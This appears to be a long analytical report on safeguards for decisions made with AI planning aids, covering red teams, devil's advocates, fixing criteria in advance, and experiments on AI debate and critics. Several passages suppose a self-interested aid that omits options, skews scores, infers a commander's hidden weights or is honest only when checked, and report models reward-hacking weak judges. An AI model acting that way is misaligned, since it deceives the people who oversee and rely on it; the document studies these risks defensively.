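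A committee led by retired general Sami Turgeman then reviewed 25 of the military's investigations, Israel National News reports. It submitted its findings in November 2025, and former officers warned that deeper problems remained, according to Lappin's *‘Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness’*. Another retired general, Roni Numa, leads an inquiry into the handling of Jericho Wall. In preliminary findings that became public in July 2026, he blames interpretation rather than missing information. The belief that Hamas was deterred lasted through three chiefs of staff despite detailed intelligence, according to Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, which cites the Israeli broadcaster Kan.

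Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* notes that Numa's mandate doesn't extend to politicians, although Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly first heard about the plan in 2018. On the third anniversary of the attack, Israel still had no state commission of inquiry. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports that critics of the government fear lost evidence and confused testimony. So there is no full independent account of how the devil's advocate unit's warnings were handled.

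### How dissent becomes a formality

Dissenters often can't see the raw information. Thomson writes that in Washington, senior generalists excluded the experts more completely as an issue became more sensitive, and that in a crisis they considered the briefing papers too sensitive even for specialists to review. In Israel, the unit's head had a theory about why Hamas would want a war, while the sergeant and the sentries had evidence that it was preparing for one. The theory and the evidence would have been much more persuasive together. Hanauer and Connell found that informal channels limited how widely such reports circulated.

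A dissenter also usually has no power to delay anything. Ball could write a memo and the devil's advocate unit could send a note, but nobody had to answer before the next decision. Even senior officers could be slow to raise an alarm. The head of research in Israeli military intelligence says he drafted an emergency warning to Netanyahu and got permission to send it after a religious holiday, but Hamas attacked on the holiday.

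Dissenters also risk their careers. American diplomats remembered how Senate committees had pilloried colleagues who reported frankly from China in the 1940s. Thomson describes a subtler pressure that he calls the "effectiveness" trap, in which an official stays silent on one issue to keep his influence for later ones, and can go on doing so indefinitely. According to Time, a CIA officer admitted to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, that he doubted the official data on the war because of "just a feeling". McNamara later ordered that the man never come back. Israel may not have fixed this problem since the attack. Dozens of intelligence reservists have complained to the state comptroller that the military still silences dissent, according to Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset, demand accountability*.

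Finally, people discount an objection from someone whose job is to object, and they have a point. Suppose a commander reviews 100 plans, of which 10 are bad. If her devil's advocate objects to all 100, each plan he objects to still has a 10% chance of being bad. Suppose another officer objects only when he has real doubts, and he objects to 9 of the 10 bad plans and 9 of the 90 good ones. A plan he objects to has a 50% chance of being bad.

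The devil's advocate may still have good reasons, but the decision-maker needs time to hear and weigh them. With ten minutes left, she may only have time to notice who objected. Time pressure therefore hurts an assigned dissenter more than one who chooses when to speak, which is another reason, besides the laboratory results, to prefer real doubters.

### The US Army's red-team school

To train its own critics, the US Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2006, with a mandate to help students escape the influence of Western military thought (U.S. Army, 2014). The school taught critical thinking, cultural empathy, self-awareness and ways to reduce groupthink (UFMCS, *What We Do and How*). Its longest course, mainly for majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, lasted 18 weeks, including one week on a practical exercise.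 Students covered non-Western theory, world religions and case studies, according to the UFMCS course list.

The curriculum addresses some of the problems seen in Israel. Israeli officers assumed that Hamas wanted quiet and a growing economy, and an officer trained to reason from the other side's values might have questioned this sooner. But training in cultural empathy doesn't give a graduate access to raw intelligence or the right to delay a plan.

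In October 2020 the school's director, Mark French, announced that the Army would stop funding it a year later and spend its $2.5 million on other priorities. French said that the whole Department of Defense would then be unable to train red teamers, according to Red Team Thinking's *U.S. Army Moves To Close Red Teaming University* (2020). His own school was losing its budget, so his claim doesn't settle whether other military schools later took over some of the teaching. Critics quoted by Coffee or Die linked the closure to a shift of money toward high-tech war with Russia or China. One former Special Forces commander compared it to the years after Vietnam, when the Army decided it would never fight another counterinsurgency.

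We can't tell from a course list and a budget cut whether the graduates improved any decisions. The closure does show how easily an army can drop this safeguard. A red team has trouble defending its budget when it succeeds, because it can't point to the disasters it prevented.

### A review that changed a decision

Johnson did change course in 1968. After a large communist offensive that winter, the military asked for about 206,000 more troops, and Johnson had Clark Clifford, his incoming defense secretary, lead a review. Clifford asked whether the extra troops would be enough and how long the war would then last, and the generals couldn't tell him. About a month after the review began, Johnson announced that he would send only a small fraction of the troops and stop bombing most of North Vietnam. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books praised a memoir by Townsend Hoopes, a Pentagon official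 at the time, for its inside account of how Johnson came to de-escalate. Johnson apparently began to regret de-escalating afterward.

Clifford had most of the advantages Ball lacked. He could question the generals directly, and the troop request had to wait for his review. His career wasn't at much risk. Johnson had also expected him to support the war, so nobody could dismiss his doubts as part of his job.

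Johnson might have refused most of the troops even without the review, because the offensive had shaken public support for the war in an election year. Clifford was also a powerful official who changed his mind while doing his job, not a red team. At most, the case supports giving a review to someone with authority who hasn't already taken the dissenting side.

### Multiple advocacy

Alexander George, a political scientist, proposed a system in which several officials each argue for an option they actually favor. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, gives the executive three tasks:

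- Make sure that advocates cover the range of interesting options.
- Even out the resources that advocates need to argue well, or compensate for the differences.
- Watch for malfunctions in the process and correct them before they affect the choice.

He names nine malfunctions, including having no advocate for an unpopular option and depending on a single channel of information. He also requires enough time for debate.

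Rivalry between departments produces some disagreement, but the strongest department may simply win. George wanted someone to manage the debate and to bring in outsiders if no one in the organization would argue for an option. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* calls this a "mixed system" because it combines central management with competition.

In the evacuation, a naval officer would argue for the boats, a transport officer for the roads and a civilian negotiator for the truce. The naval officer knows about the repaired pier and has a professional interest in the sea route, so he doesn't need to pretend to favor it. This arrangement addresses two weaknesses of official dissent, poor information and automatic disagreement. It doesn't protect a junior officer from a resentful superior, and a stubborn commander can still ignore all three advocates. The manager also needs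 enough standing to make powerful colleagues share their information, and a president's assistant may not have it.

Multiple advocacy takes time, which is its main weakness for urgent decisions. A tired commander may also get less out of the debate. Thomson considered fatigue the most underrated factor in foreign policy, because exhausted officials lose their imagination and "a sense of possibility". But the commander can assign the advocates and give them access to the data weeks earlier. On the day, each could have one minute to speak.

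The cases suggest some conditions for an effective red team, and most of the work for them can also happen in advance.

| Condition | In the evacuation | With ten minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Access to raw information | The team can read the harbor log, not just the aid's summary | Works if the team already has access |
| A right to an answer | The commander answers the main objection before she signs | Takes about a minute |
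| Protection for the team's careers | Someone outside her command decides their next jobs | Works if settled beforehand |
| Freedom to agree | The team can report that it found no serious problem | Saves time |
| A way to test claims | An officer calls the harbor | Works only for quick checks |

As an example of the last condition, Hanauer and Connell suggest that Israeli analysts could have played out Jericho Wall as a war game to see whether Hamas was capable of it. A test like this might have been harder to dismiss than another memo. But they doubt that the devil's advocate unit would have convinced leaders who were so sure of their beliefs, however many staff it had. The Hoover Institution likewise found that elected and unelected officials shared the mistaken ideas, so a commander above the doubters may have the same blind spot as the staff below them.

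### Cases chosen because they ended badly

Ball and the Israeli unit are famous because disasters followed. Suppose a devil's advocate warns of an attack 40 times over 20 years and is right twice. Historians will study the two correct warnings, which leaders ignored, and may conclude that the leaders should have listened. They probably won't study the other 38, which leaders were right to ignore. To judge the Israeli unit fairly, an inquiry would need a record of all its warnings since 1973, including the wrong ones, and of what leaders did about each.

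Selection also hides successes, because nobody investigates an ambush that a red team prevented. As with slanted lists, the known cases can't show how often red teams fail or whether organizations with red teams do better than those without them.

### When the red team uses the planners' AI

An AI aid can help a red team. A naval lieutenant with no staff could use one to calculate loading times and write up the sea route to the same standard as the transport office's account of the roads. This would serve George's second task. But if he uses the same aid that left out the boats, he may get the same outdated harbor data. George's single channel of information would then supply both the plan and the criticism of it.

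The agreement between them would also lead a commander who thinks the red team is independent to trust the aid's list of options too much. Suppose the aid leaves out the best option in 20 of 100 briefings. A red team with its own sources notices half of these gaps and never raises a false alarm. It reports no gap in 90 briefings, and the list includes the best option in 80 of those, or 89%. If the team instead relies entirely on the same aid and misses every gap, it reports no gap in all 100 briefings, and the list includes the best option in only 80% of them.

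Asking the same aid directly about boats can help if it left them out because its planning template had no heading for them, but not if its harbor data are wrong. A self-interested aid can discourage both teams from using the boats. A capable aid could also recognize the red team's requests and give it objections that the planners can easily answer. Both teams would then appear to be doing their jobs, but the commander would still take the north road.

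Numa's inquiry came across a related problem with a simpler technology. According to Israel National News' *This is how the intelligence failure happened*, he was shocked to find that serious people in some units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the culture. A devil's advocate who reads only the transcript can question the analyst's interpretation, but he can't hear the tone of voice that the transcript leaves out, so he needs the recording and someone who can understand it. For the same reason, the red team in the evacuation needs the harbormaster's phone number as well as access to the aid.

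## Setting criteria and generating options before seeing the machine's list

Red teams and devil's advocates usually start from an existing list. Before the commander opens the aid's briefing, she can also write down her criteria and how much each one matters, and she and her staff can write down their own courses of action.

### Criteria that bend toward a favorite

People who already like one option tend to decide that its strengths are what the job requires. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three studies in which participants assigned male and female applicants to stereotypically male or female jobs. Participants changed their idea of what the job needed to suit whatever credentials the applicant of the favored gender had, rather than seeing different strengths in the men and women. For police chief, they rated education as more important if the man was the educated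 one. The discrimination disappeared when participants had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

The commander could do the same when choosing a road. If the north road appeals to her because it's at the top of the page, she may come to feel that speed matters most, since speed is its strength. An officer who checked her facts would find no mistake. The parallel isn't exact, because the participants in the hiring studies already had their preference, while hers would come from the briefing.

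Having a favorite also affects how people read the evidence, and fixing the criteria in advance doesn't prevent that. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative*, Russo, Carlson and Meloy (2006) identified, for each participant, an option that the person liked less than another. They then presented the facts about both, starting with those that favored the less-liked option. Once participants leaned toward that option, they judged later facts too favorably to it, and many chose it. An aid could do this to the commander by opening with two true facts about the north road.

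Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) propose a remedy for both problems in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*. Their "mediating assessments protocol" has three parts:

1. Before looking at a proposal, the decision-makers agree on a short list of things to assess, such as risk and speed.
2. They make each assessment separately and from evidence, so that a good score on one doesn't color the next.
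3. They put off any overall judgment until all the assessments are finished, and then discuss them together.

The protocol delays intuitive judgment rather than replacing it with a formula. The idea comes from structured job interviews. In the 1950s, Kahneman introduced one in the Israeli army that had interviewers score recruits on one trait at a time before giving an overall impression. It predicted soldiers' performance better than the looser interview it replaced. That is decent evidence for the principle, but the protocol itself is advice to executives and has had no controlled test on strategic decisions.

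In the evacuation, one officer could score every route for risk while another scores each one for speed. Neither would need to know which route the aid recommends.

### When the Army fixes its criteria

US Army doctrine already calls for setting criteria before developing options. The Army's planning process has seven steps: receiving the mission, analyzing it, developing courses of action, testing them in a war game, comparing them, approving one and writing the orders. Under *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a 2020 Army guide for staff officers, the staff proposes evaluation criteria at a briefing toward the end of the second step. The commander approves them then or shortly afterward, and the staff develops courses of action in the third step. Under Army planning manuals, the chief of staff or executive officer normally proposes how to weight the criteria, and the commander can change the weights.

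Weights are easy to get wrong. In April 2016, a revision of the U.S. Army's *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) corrected errors in how to weight criteria. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) has since replaced that manual's planning chapters. Schropfer (2016), an Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review*, calls improper weighting a common mistake. In one of his examples, plan A ranks first on the more important of two criteria and second on the other, and plan B does the reverse. A rank of 1 is best, so the lowest total wins. Plan A wins by 4 to 5 if the staff doubles the weight of the more important criterion, but B wins by the same score if the staff doubles the other one by mistake. In another example, B ranks first on three of four criteria, but the two plans tie at 18 because the remaining criterion has a weight of 6.

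Other procedures set the criteria or their weights later. In Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria* lesson, the commander specifies the criteria just before the war game, when the options already exist. *Risk-Decision Methodology* (Brender, 2025) suggests using the two to four greatest risks to the mission and the force as criteria. Planners would identify these risks early but weight them only after the war game. Brender, a retired major who has taught the planning process, requires risks to the mission to outweigh risks to the force, and otherwise leaves the weights "completely at the planner's discretion". A planner whose preferred option has just done badly on one criterion could therefore decide, in good faith, that this criterion matters less.

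With AI planning tools, someone may have chosen the criteria before the mission existed. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how the Army's experimental COA-GPT evaluates its plans. A plan gains 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain and loses 10 if a friendly unit is lost or retreats. The system also counts casualties on both sides. Gallitelli, an Italian army major, warns that the plan that kills the most enemies could look best even though it leaves out a better maneuver, such as an encirclement that avoids needless losses.

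| Procedure | What is fixed, and when | What planners know by then |
|---|---|---|
| Army staff guide | criteria, during mission analysis | the mission and the situation |
| Marine Corps lesson | criteria, just before the war game | the options |
| Brender's method | weights, after the war game | the options and how each one did |
| COA-GPT | scoring rules, in the software | nothing about this mission |

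None of COA-GPT's measures counts civilians who get out by nightfall. If a system like this produced the commander's list, the plans on it would already have been selected using someone else's criteria, even if she set her own before reading it. She therefore needs to set her criteria before the system generates its options, or at least find out which criteria it used to score them.

Even when a staff follows the Army's sequence on paper, someone may already have a favorite plan. When the commander approves the criteria, she may also issue guidance that names courses of action she wants the staff to examine and others she won't accept. Brender also describes staffs that habitually produce one plan the commander has directed, "with two throwaways". If everyone knows which plan will win, the staff can pick criteria to match it before writing down any options.

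### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose the aid scores the north road (A) and the airlift (C) out of 10 on three criteria. Higher scores are better, so a score of 8 for risk means a fairly safe route.

| | A | C | Weight if risk matters most | Weight if speed matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Speed | 9 | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Fuel | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A's total | | | 5.7 | 6.7 |
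| C's total | | | 6.5 | 5.9 |

Each plan's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. C wins with the first set of weights, scoring 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.5, and A wins with the second. If risk and speed are weighted 0.4 each, the two plans tie at 6.2.

Both sets of weights are defensible for an evacuation under threat. A commander who chooses between them after seeing the scores is in effect choosing between the road and the airlift, and an aid can steer her toward the road just by reminding her how soon night will fall. If she has already written down 0.5 for risk, she can still change her mind, but she has to cross out the number, and her staff can ask why.

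She also has to say what the scores mean. Suppose the north road takes one hour and the airlift five. On a scale where 10 means no time and 0 means ten hours, they score 9 and 5, as in the table. If 0 means twenty hours instead, they score 9.5 and 7.5. With the weights that favor speed, the north road (A) now totals 6.95 and the airlift (C) totals 7.15, so the airlift wins, though the travel times and weights are the same. Whoever sets the scale after the weights are fixed can cancel their effect. The commander could prevent this by adding a line such as "zero for speed means nightfall".

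Setting the weights first does not check the scores. If the aid gives the airlift 6 for risk instead of 8, its total under the first set of weights drops to 5.5 and the north road wins. The commander will then choose the wrong option even though she followed her own criteria. Someone has to check at least the scores that would change the result, independently of the aid, which here means asking a pilot about the airlift.

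The weights don't restore the missing options either. Suppose the sea route (D) would score 9 for risk, 7 for speed and 6 for fuel. Its total would be 7.8 with the first set of weights and 7.4 with the second, beating both A and C each time. But the table has no column for it or for the truce (E). The commander could get a weak warning that options are missing by writing down, along with the weights, the lowest total she would accept without a further search. If she had written 7, the airlift's 6.5 would prompt her staff to look for something better. This check could fail if the aid controls the scores, because it could give the option it favors a 7.1.

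### What people leave off their own lists

Criteria written in advance can still be incomplete. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked people to list their objectives for decisions that mattered to them, then had them pick the relevant ones from a longer list. In three studies, people had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as their own. The omitted objectives were about as important to them as the ones they had listed. The researchers found the same in a case study at a technology firm.

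Our commander listed risk, speed and fuel. She may have forgotten that some of the 400 people can't walk, or that she'll need the same trucks tomorrow. A forgotten criterion has a weight of zero, which can distort the totals more than a slightly wrong weight would.

In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), the same three researchers tried several kinds of help. Two worked best. One was giving people the names of categories to think about. The other was telling them that they had missed important objectives and challenging them to do better. Both increased the number of objectives without lowering their quality. Showing people sample objectives helped less. The direct challenge seems to have worked better than the printed notice on the pruned fault trees, perhaps because people can ignore a notice more easily than a demand to add to their own list.

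Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, found that people working unaided also overlooked many worthwhile alternatives, and that they created more and better ones when they used their objectives as prompts. Before the commander uses her criteria to compare options, she can therefore take each criterion in turn and ask what would do best on that one alone. For speed, the answer is probably a road. For fuel, it is walking, which is safe only under a truce. This leads her to E, which her aid's planning templates would never have produced.

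Brender's method has a similar step, which is a better reason to use the method than his late weighting. For each risk, planners list several general ways to counter it before they write any plan. For instance, they might counter enemy air defenses with artillery or with a deception that draws the enemy's attention elsewhere, and each can lead to a different course of action. He insists that the risks be quantities, such as enemy vehicles or liters of fuel, which excludes factors like public sentiment. That restriction would tend to lead planners to propose convoys and airlifts more often than truces.

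This makes asking people for their criteria first somewhat more useful than it looks when judged only as a defense against how options are presented. However, the studies dealt with decisions people knew well, such as those about their own careers and education, and a staff officer in an unfamiliar town has less knowledge to draw on.

### Why the machine's list should come second

The commander could read the aid's list first and then ask her staff for additions. This is quicker, because the staff don't have to write down options the aid has already listed, but people who have seen examples tend to think of a narrower range of options.

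Jansson and Smith (1991) named the effect in *Design Fixation*. Designers who saw an example before they began copied its features, including its flaws, more often than those who didn't. In a task to design a spill-proof coffee cup, some copied a straw that the instructions had ruled out.

Newer experiments have found similar effects with AI. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024), in *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, showed 60 people an example and asked them to sketch ideas. People who could use an AI image generator stuck more closely to the example than people without support, and produced fewer ideas, with less variety and originality.

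*Timing Matters* (Qin and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the commander's choice because it compared using a language model from the start with using it only after a period of independent thinking. Among 60 participants coming up with ideas for a piece of writing, those who had the model from the start produced fewer original ideas of their own and felt less confident in their creative ability. Qin and colleagues recommend delaying the model's help.

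The effect may even continue after the AI's help ends. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, ran two experiments with 1,100 people in total, some of whom worked with a language model before a final round in which everyone worked alone. The model improved results while people were using it, but in the final round those who had used it did no better than the control group and in some respects did worse. This gives some support to Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who argue from Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that commanders and staffs keep their judgment only by exercising it, and that repeated deference to AI will erode it. They offer no experiment of their own, though, and results from a single session on a computer may not hold over a military career.

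All these results support having people come up with their own ideas before they see the machine's. The results come from drawings and story ideas, though, and an artist gains from being original, while a commander needs an option that works, however dull. Still, an officer who has just read "north road, south road, airlift" and is asked for another way out will probably think of a third road before a ferry.

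### Judging before seeing the advice

A related body of research asks people to make a decision, not just list options, before they see an AI's recommendation. Much of it began with *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). Its 199 participants had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a pictured meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make a choice before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked. People followed the AI's bad advice less often with these "cognitive forcing" designs than with designs that simply showed the advice and an explanation. However, they disliked the designs that helped them most. The benefit also went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is a problem for a safeguard meant to protect everyone.

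Later experiments with professionals gave more mixed results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong, so they resisted its corrections as well as its errors. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first didn't make the task take longer, which surprised the researchers.

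In a study by Agudo and colleagues (2024), *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process*, people judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from what they thought was an AI system. Incorrect support reduced their accuracy more if they saw it before making their own judgment.

With a strong AI system, it may hardly matter whether the person or the AI goes first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases. The AI gave its opinion first in one arrangement and the clinician did in the other. In both, the AI then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Average scores were 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the clinician did, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 90%.

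These results are consistent if the value of judging first depends on how often the machine is wrong, because a person's independent answer has few errors to catch when the machine is nearly always right. The commander can't learn from them how often her own aid is wrong, and high average accuracy wouldn't reassure her about an aid with a stake in the trucks. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was trying to help, and its summary put both opinions side by side. A self-interested aid might present them less fairly.

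In most of these experiments, people also judged answers they had been shown, so the experiments are better evidence about resisting a recommendation than about finding a missing option.

### When the staff's options are worse

The obvious objection is that unaided officers may produce a poor list, so tired people would spend time on inferior plans. In the Air Force experiment, officers' options scored about half as well for viability as the best machine-made ones. Gallitelli notes that human staffs can typically evaluate two or three courses of action, while COA-GPT can generate dozens.

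The staff's list doesn't have to be better than the aid's to be useful, because the commander will read both. Suppose the aid's list contains the best option in 80 of 100 briefings, and the staff's list contains it in only 40. If the staff is as likely to think of the best option when the aid misses it as at any other time, it will supply that option in 8 of the 20 briefings where the aid doesn't, so the commander will see the best option in 88 briefings instead of 80.

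That calculation holds only if the staff's gaps differ from the aid's. Officers who learned planning from the same doctrine that went into the aid may also think only of vehicles and aircraft, and then the 8 could shrink to 1 or 2. For the same reason, a second AI system could write the independent list only if it didn't share the first one's gaps. Including someone with another background, such as the naval lieutenant who knows about the pier, would help.

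The radiologists' result suggests a subtler drawback. A commander who has chosen the south road on her own may cling to it even when the aid offers something better. She can instead ask her officers to each list a few possibilities without ranking them or stating a preference, so that nobody has a position to defend when the aid's list arrives. This gives up some of the protection of judging first. I expect the trade to be worth it where the worry is that the aid will omit options, though no experiment has directly compared the two approaches.

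### When the aid knows the criteria

The second objection is that criteria also reveal the commander's preferences to the aid. An aid that favors the north road and has her weight of 0.5 on risk can calculate that it only needs to lower the airlift's risk score from 8 to 6. It can also leave out the safest options, since she would prefer those.

If the decision-maker hid all her criteria from the aid, an honest aid would be less useful. As in Dong and colleagues' model, it would need a longer list of options to cover what she hadn't told it. As a compromise, she can tell the aid her criteria but not their weights. She writes the weights down and gives them to a staff officer, who applies them after the aid has delivered its options and scores.

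Hiding the weights from a dishonest aid forces it to tell a bigger lie. Suppose it has to allow for her putting as much as 0.7 on risk, with 0.1 on speed and 0.2 on fuel. The north road would then score 4.7, and the aid would have to cut the airlift's risk score to about 4.5 to keep the airlift's total below that. A pilot might accept a 6 as a cautious estimate of an 8, but he is more likely to question a 4.

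Sealing the weights works less well against a capable aid that has briefed the same commander every morning for a year, because it can estimate her weights from her past choices. Who supplies the scores then matters more than whether the weights are sealed, so the travel times and risk estimates have to come from people or instruments the aid doesn't control.

The staff's own options need the same protection. If the staff mentions boats to the aid before it finishes its list, the aid can add the sea route itself, with a gloomy paragraph about the sea state. The staff should hold its list back until the aid has delivered its own. One officer should then write up every option from both lists in the same format and at the same length.

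## Experiments with AI debate and AI critics

A staff that writes its own list of options needs people and time. A commander who is short of both could have a second AI system challenge the first. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a procedure for this, meant for questions that are too hard for a person to judge unaided:

1. Both systems see the question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
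3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system told her the most useful true things.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each of them to win.

The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A system with a false answer has to defend every claim it makes, while its opponent only has to show the judge one that fails. If this is true, systems trained to win debates should learn to give honest answers, because those are the easiest to defend.

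An example from Irving and colleagues shows why the judge can know much less than the debaters. Suppose the first system claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, which is too many. It must then say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too, so the second system picks that half, and they repeat the process. After about 20 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting the primes. In complexity theory, a judge who can only do quick checks could in principle settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether debate works with real people.

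### What it takes to name the sea route

Irving and colleagues' everyday example is closer to the evacuation. Two systems are asked where someone should go on vacation, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Someone who had heard only "Alaska" might not have thought of Bali. Irving and colleagues argue that if the judge can compare any two destinations, a system that opens with a poor one will lose to an opponent that names a better one. This means, they argue, that both systems should learn to open with the best destination.

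In the evacuation, the first aid recommends the north road, and the second should recommend boats. To do that, the second aid needs newer harbor data than the first has, showing that the pier is working again. Its training also has to reward it more for winning the debate than for filling trucks. And the question has to allow boats as an answer. If the commander asks the systems to debate the north road against the south road, even a perfect debate will lead her to the south road, which is worse than the boats.

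The rules also penalize a system for proposing a new option late. If the first system drops Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, Irving and colleagues would have the judge declare the system that proposed Bali the winner. This makes sense in training because it stops a losing system from changing its answer. But a commander using debate for a real decision should want to hear about the boats even if they come up late.

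The decision-maker may not need to hold a debate when she makes her choice. Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training, after which the systems can state their answers without arguing over them, and she can read two answers in a few seconds. But she is then relying on habits the systems learned in earlier debates, and a capable system might be honest only when it expects a judge to check.

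### The first tests

Irving and colleagues ran a small test in which software played both the debaters and the judge. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. One debater always named the right digit and the other a wrong one, so the right answer was always one of the two. As in the disclosure models, a debater could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six that the debaters had chosen.

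Debates in words were less successful at first. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), early debates about reading-comprehension questions often failed to make judges more accurate than simpler methods did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) reported better results when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and helped them even more when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The researchers assigned each debater one of two given answers.

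In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and again gave them two options. Debate beat "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions it. They warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see all the material, debate didn't consistently beat simply asking the judge for an answer.

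Experiments with a single adviser offer limited evidence about omission. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the human judges' errors in a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the same text can quote the missing passage. But the judges in these experiments were given both possible answers, so the experiments did not test whether an opponent would reveal an answer that the adviser had left out.

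### Human judges on contested and unfamiliar claims

Two newer experiments recorded what people believed before and after they heard from the AI systems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half skeptics. The participants judged factual claims, for example about how well homemade masks work. In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. In others, a single copy argued for a randomly assigned side.

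In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose science topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. About half of their judges started with a false general belief about the topic. In both experiments, the researchers fixed two statements in advance, one true and one false, so a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

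| Judges who were right | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, debate helped and the single adviser didn't. Carro and colleagues found the larger gain, but it is less convincing because their debate group started well below 50%, and guessing again at random would have moved the group toward 50%. Rahman and colleagues' two groups started from similar levels and completed 448 sessions each.

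In 140 of Rahman and colleagues' single-adviser sessions, the judge first gave the right answer and the adviser then argued against it. Only 49% of those judges were still right at the end. They had all recorded their first answer, but that wasn't enough to protect them. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of single-adviser sessions, compared with 9% of debates.

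These sessions took about 11 minutes each, longer than our commander has for the whole decision. If she can spare three officers, Carro and colleagues' results suggest having them read the debate and vote separately. Combining judges' votes raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, while discussion after the debate did not improve it.

She probably shouldn't let another AI system do the judging without testing it first. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

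### Critics that don't propose anything

An AI critic assesses whether another system's answer is right and explains why, but unlike a debater, it doesn't have to offer an alternative. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles, with weaker AI models as judges. The first system wrote its own answer instead of being given one by the researchers.

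In three of the five pairings of models, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two pairings, the judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, and treated its objection as evidence in itself. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it's easy to imagine a tired officer also checking less after hearing a critic's objection.

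They also found that a single critique gave most of the benefit and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. If this also holds for human judges, a commander in a hurry could read one paragraph of criticism and skip the rest of the debate.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve math problems and to criticize solutions, while a weaker model judged the results. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7% instead of 72.6%. But the critic could exploit the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this.

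A critic would help the commander if the aid had played down mines on the north road. It wouldn't necessarily help if the aid had left out the boats, because "the north road is passable" can be true even when the best option is missing. She could instead ask the critic whether the north road is the best way out of town. The correct answer would then be "no", because the sea route is better. None of the experiments with critics tested this kind of question.

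### AI devil's advocates in human groups

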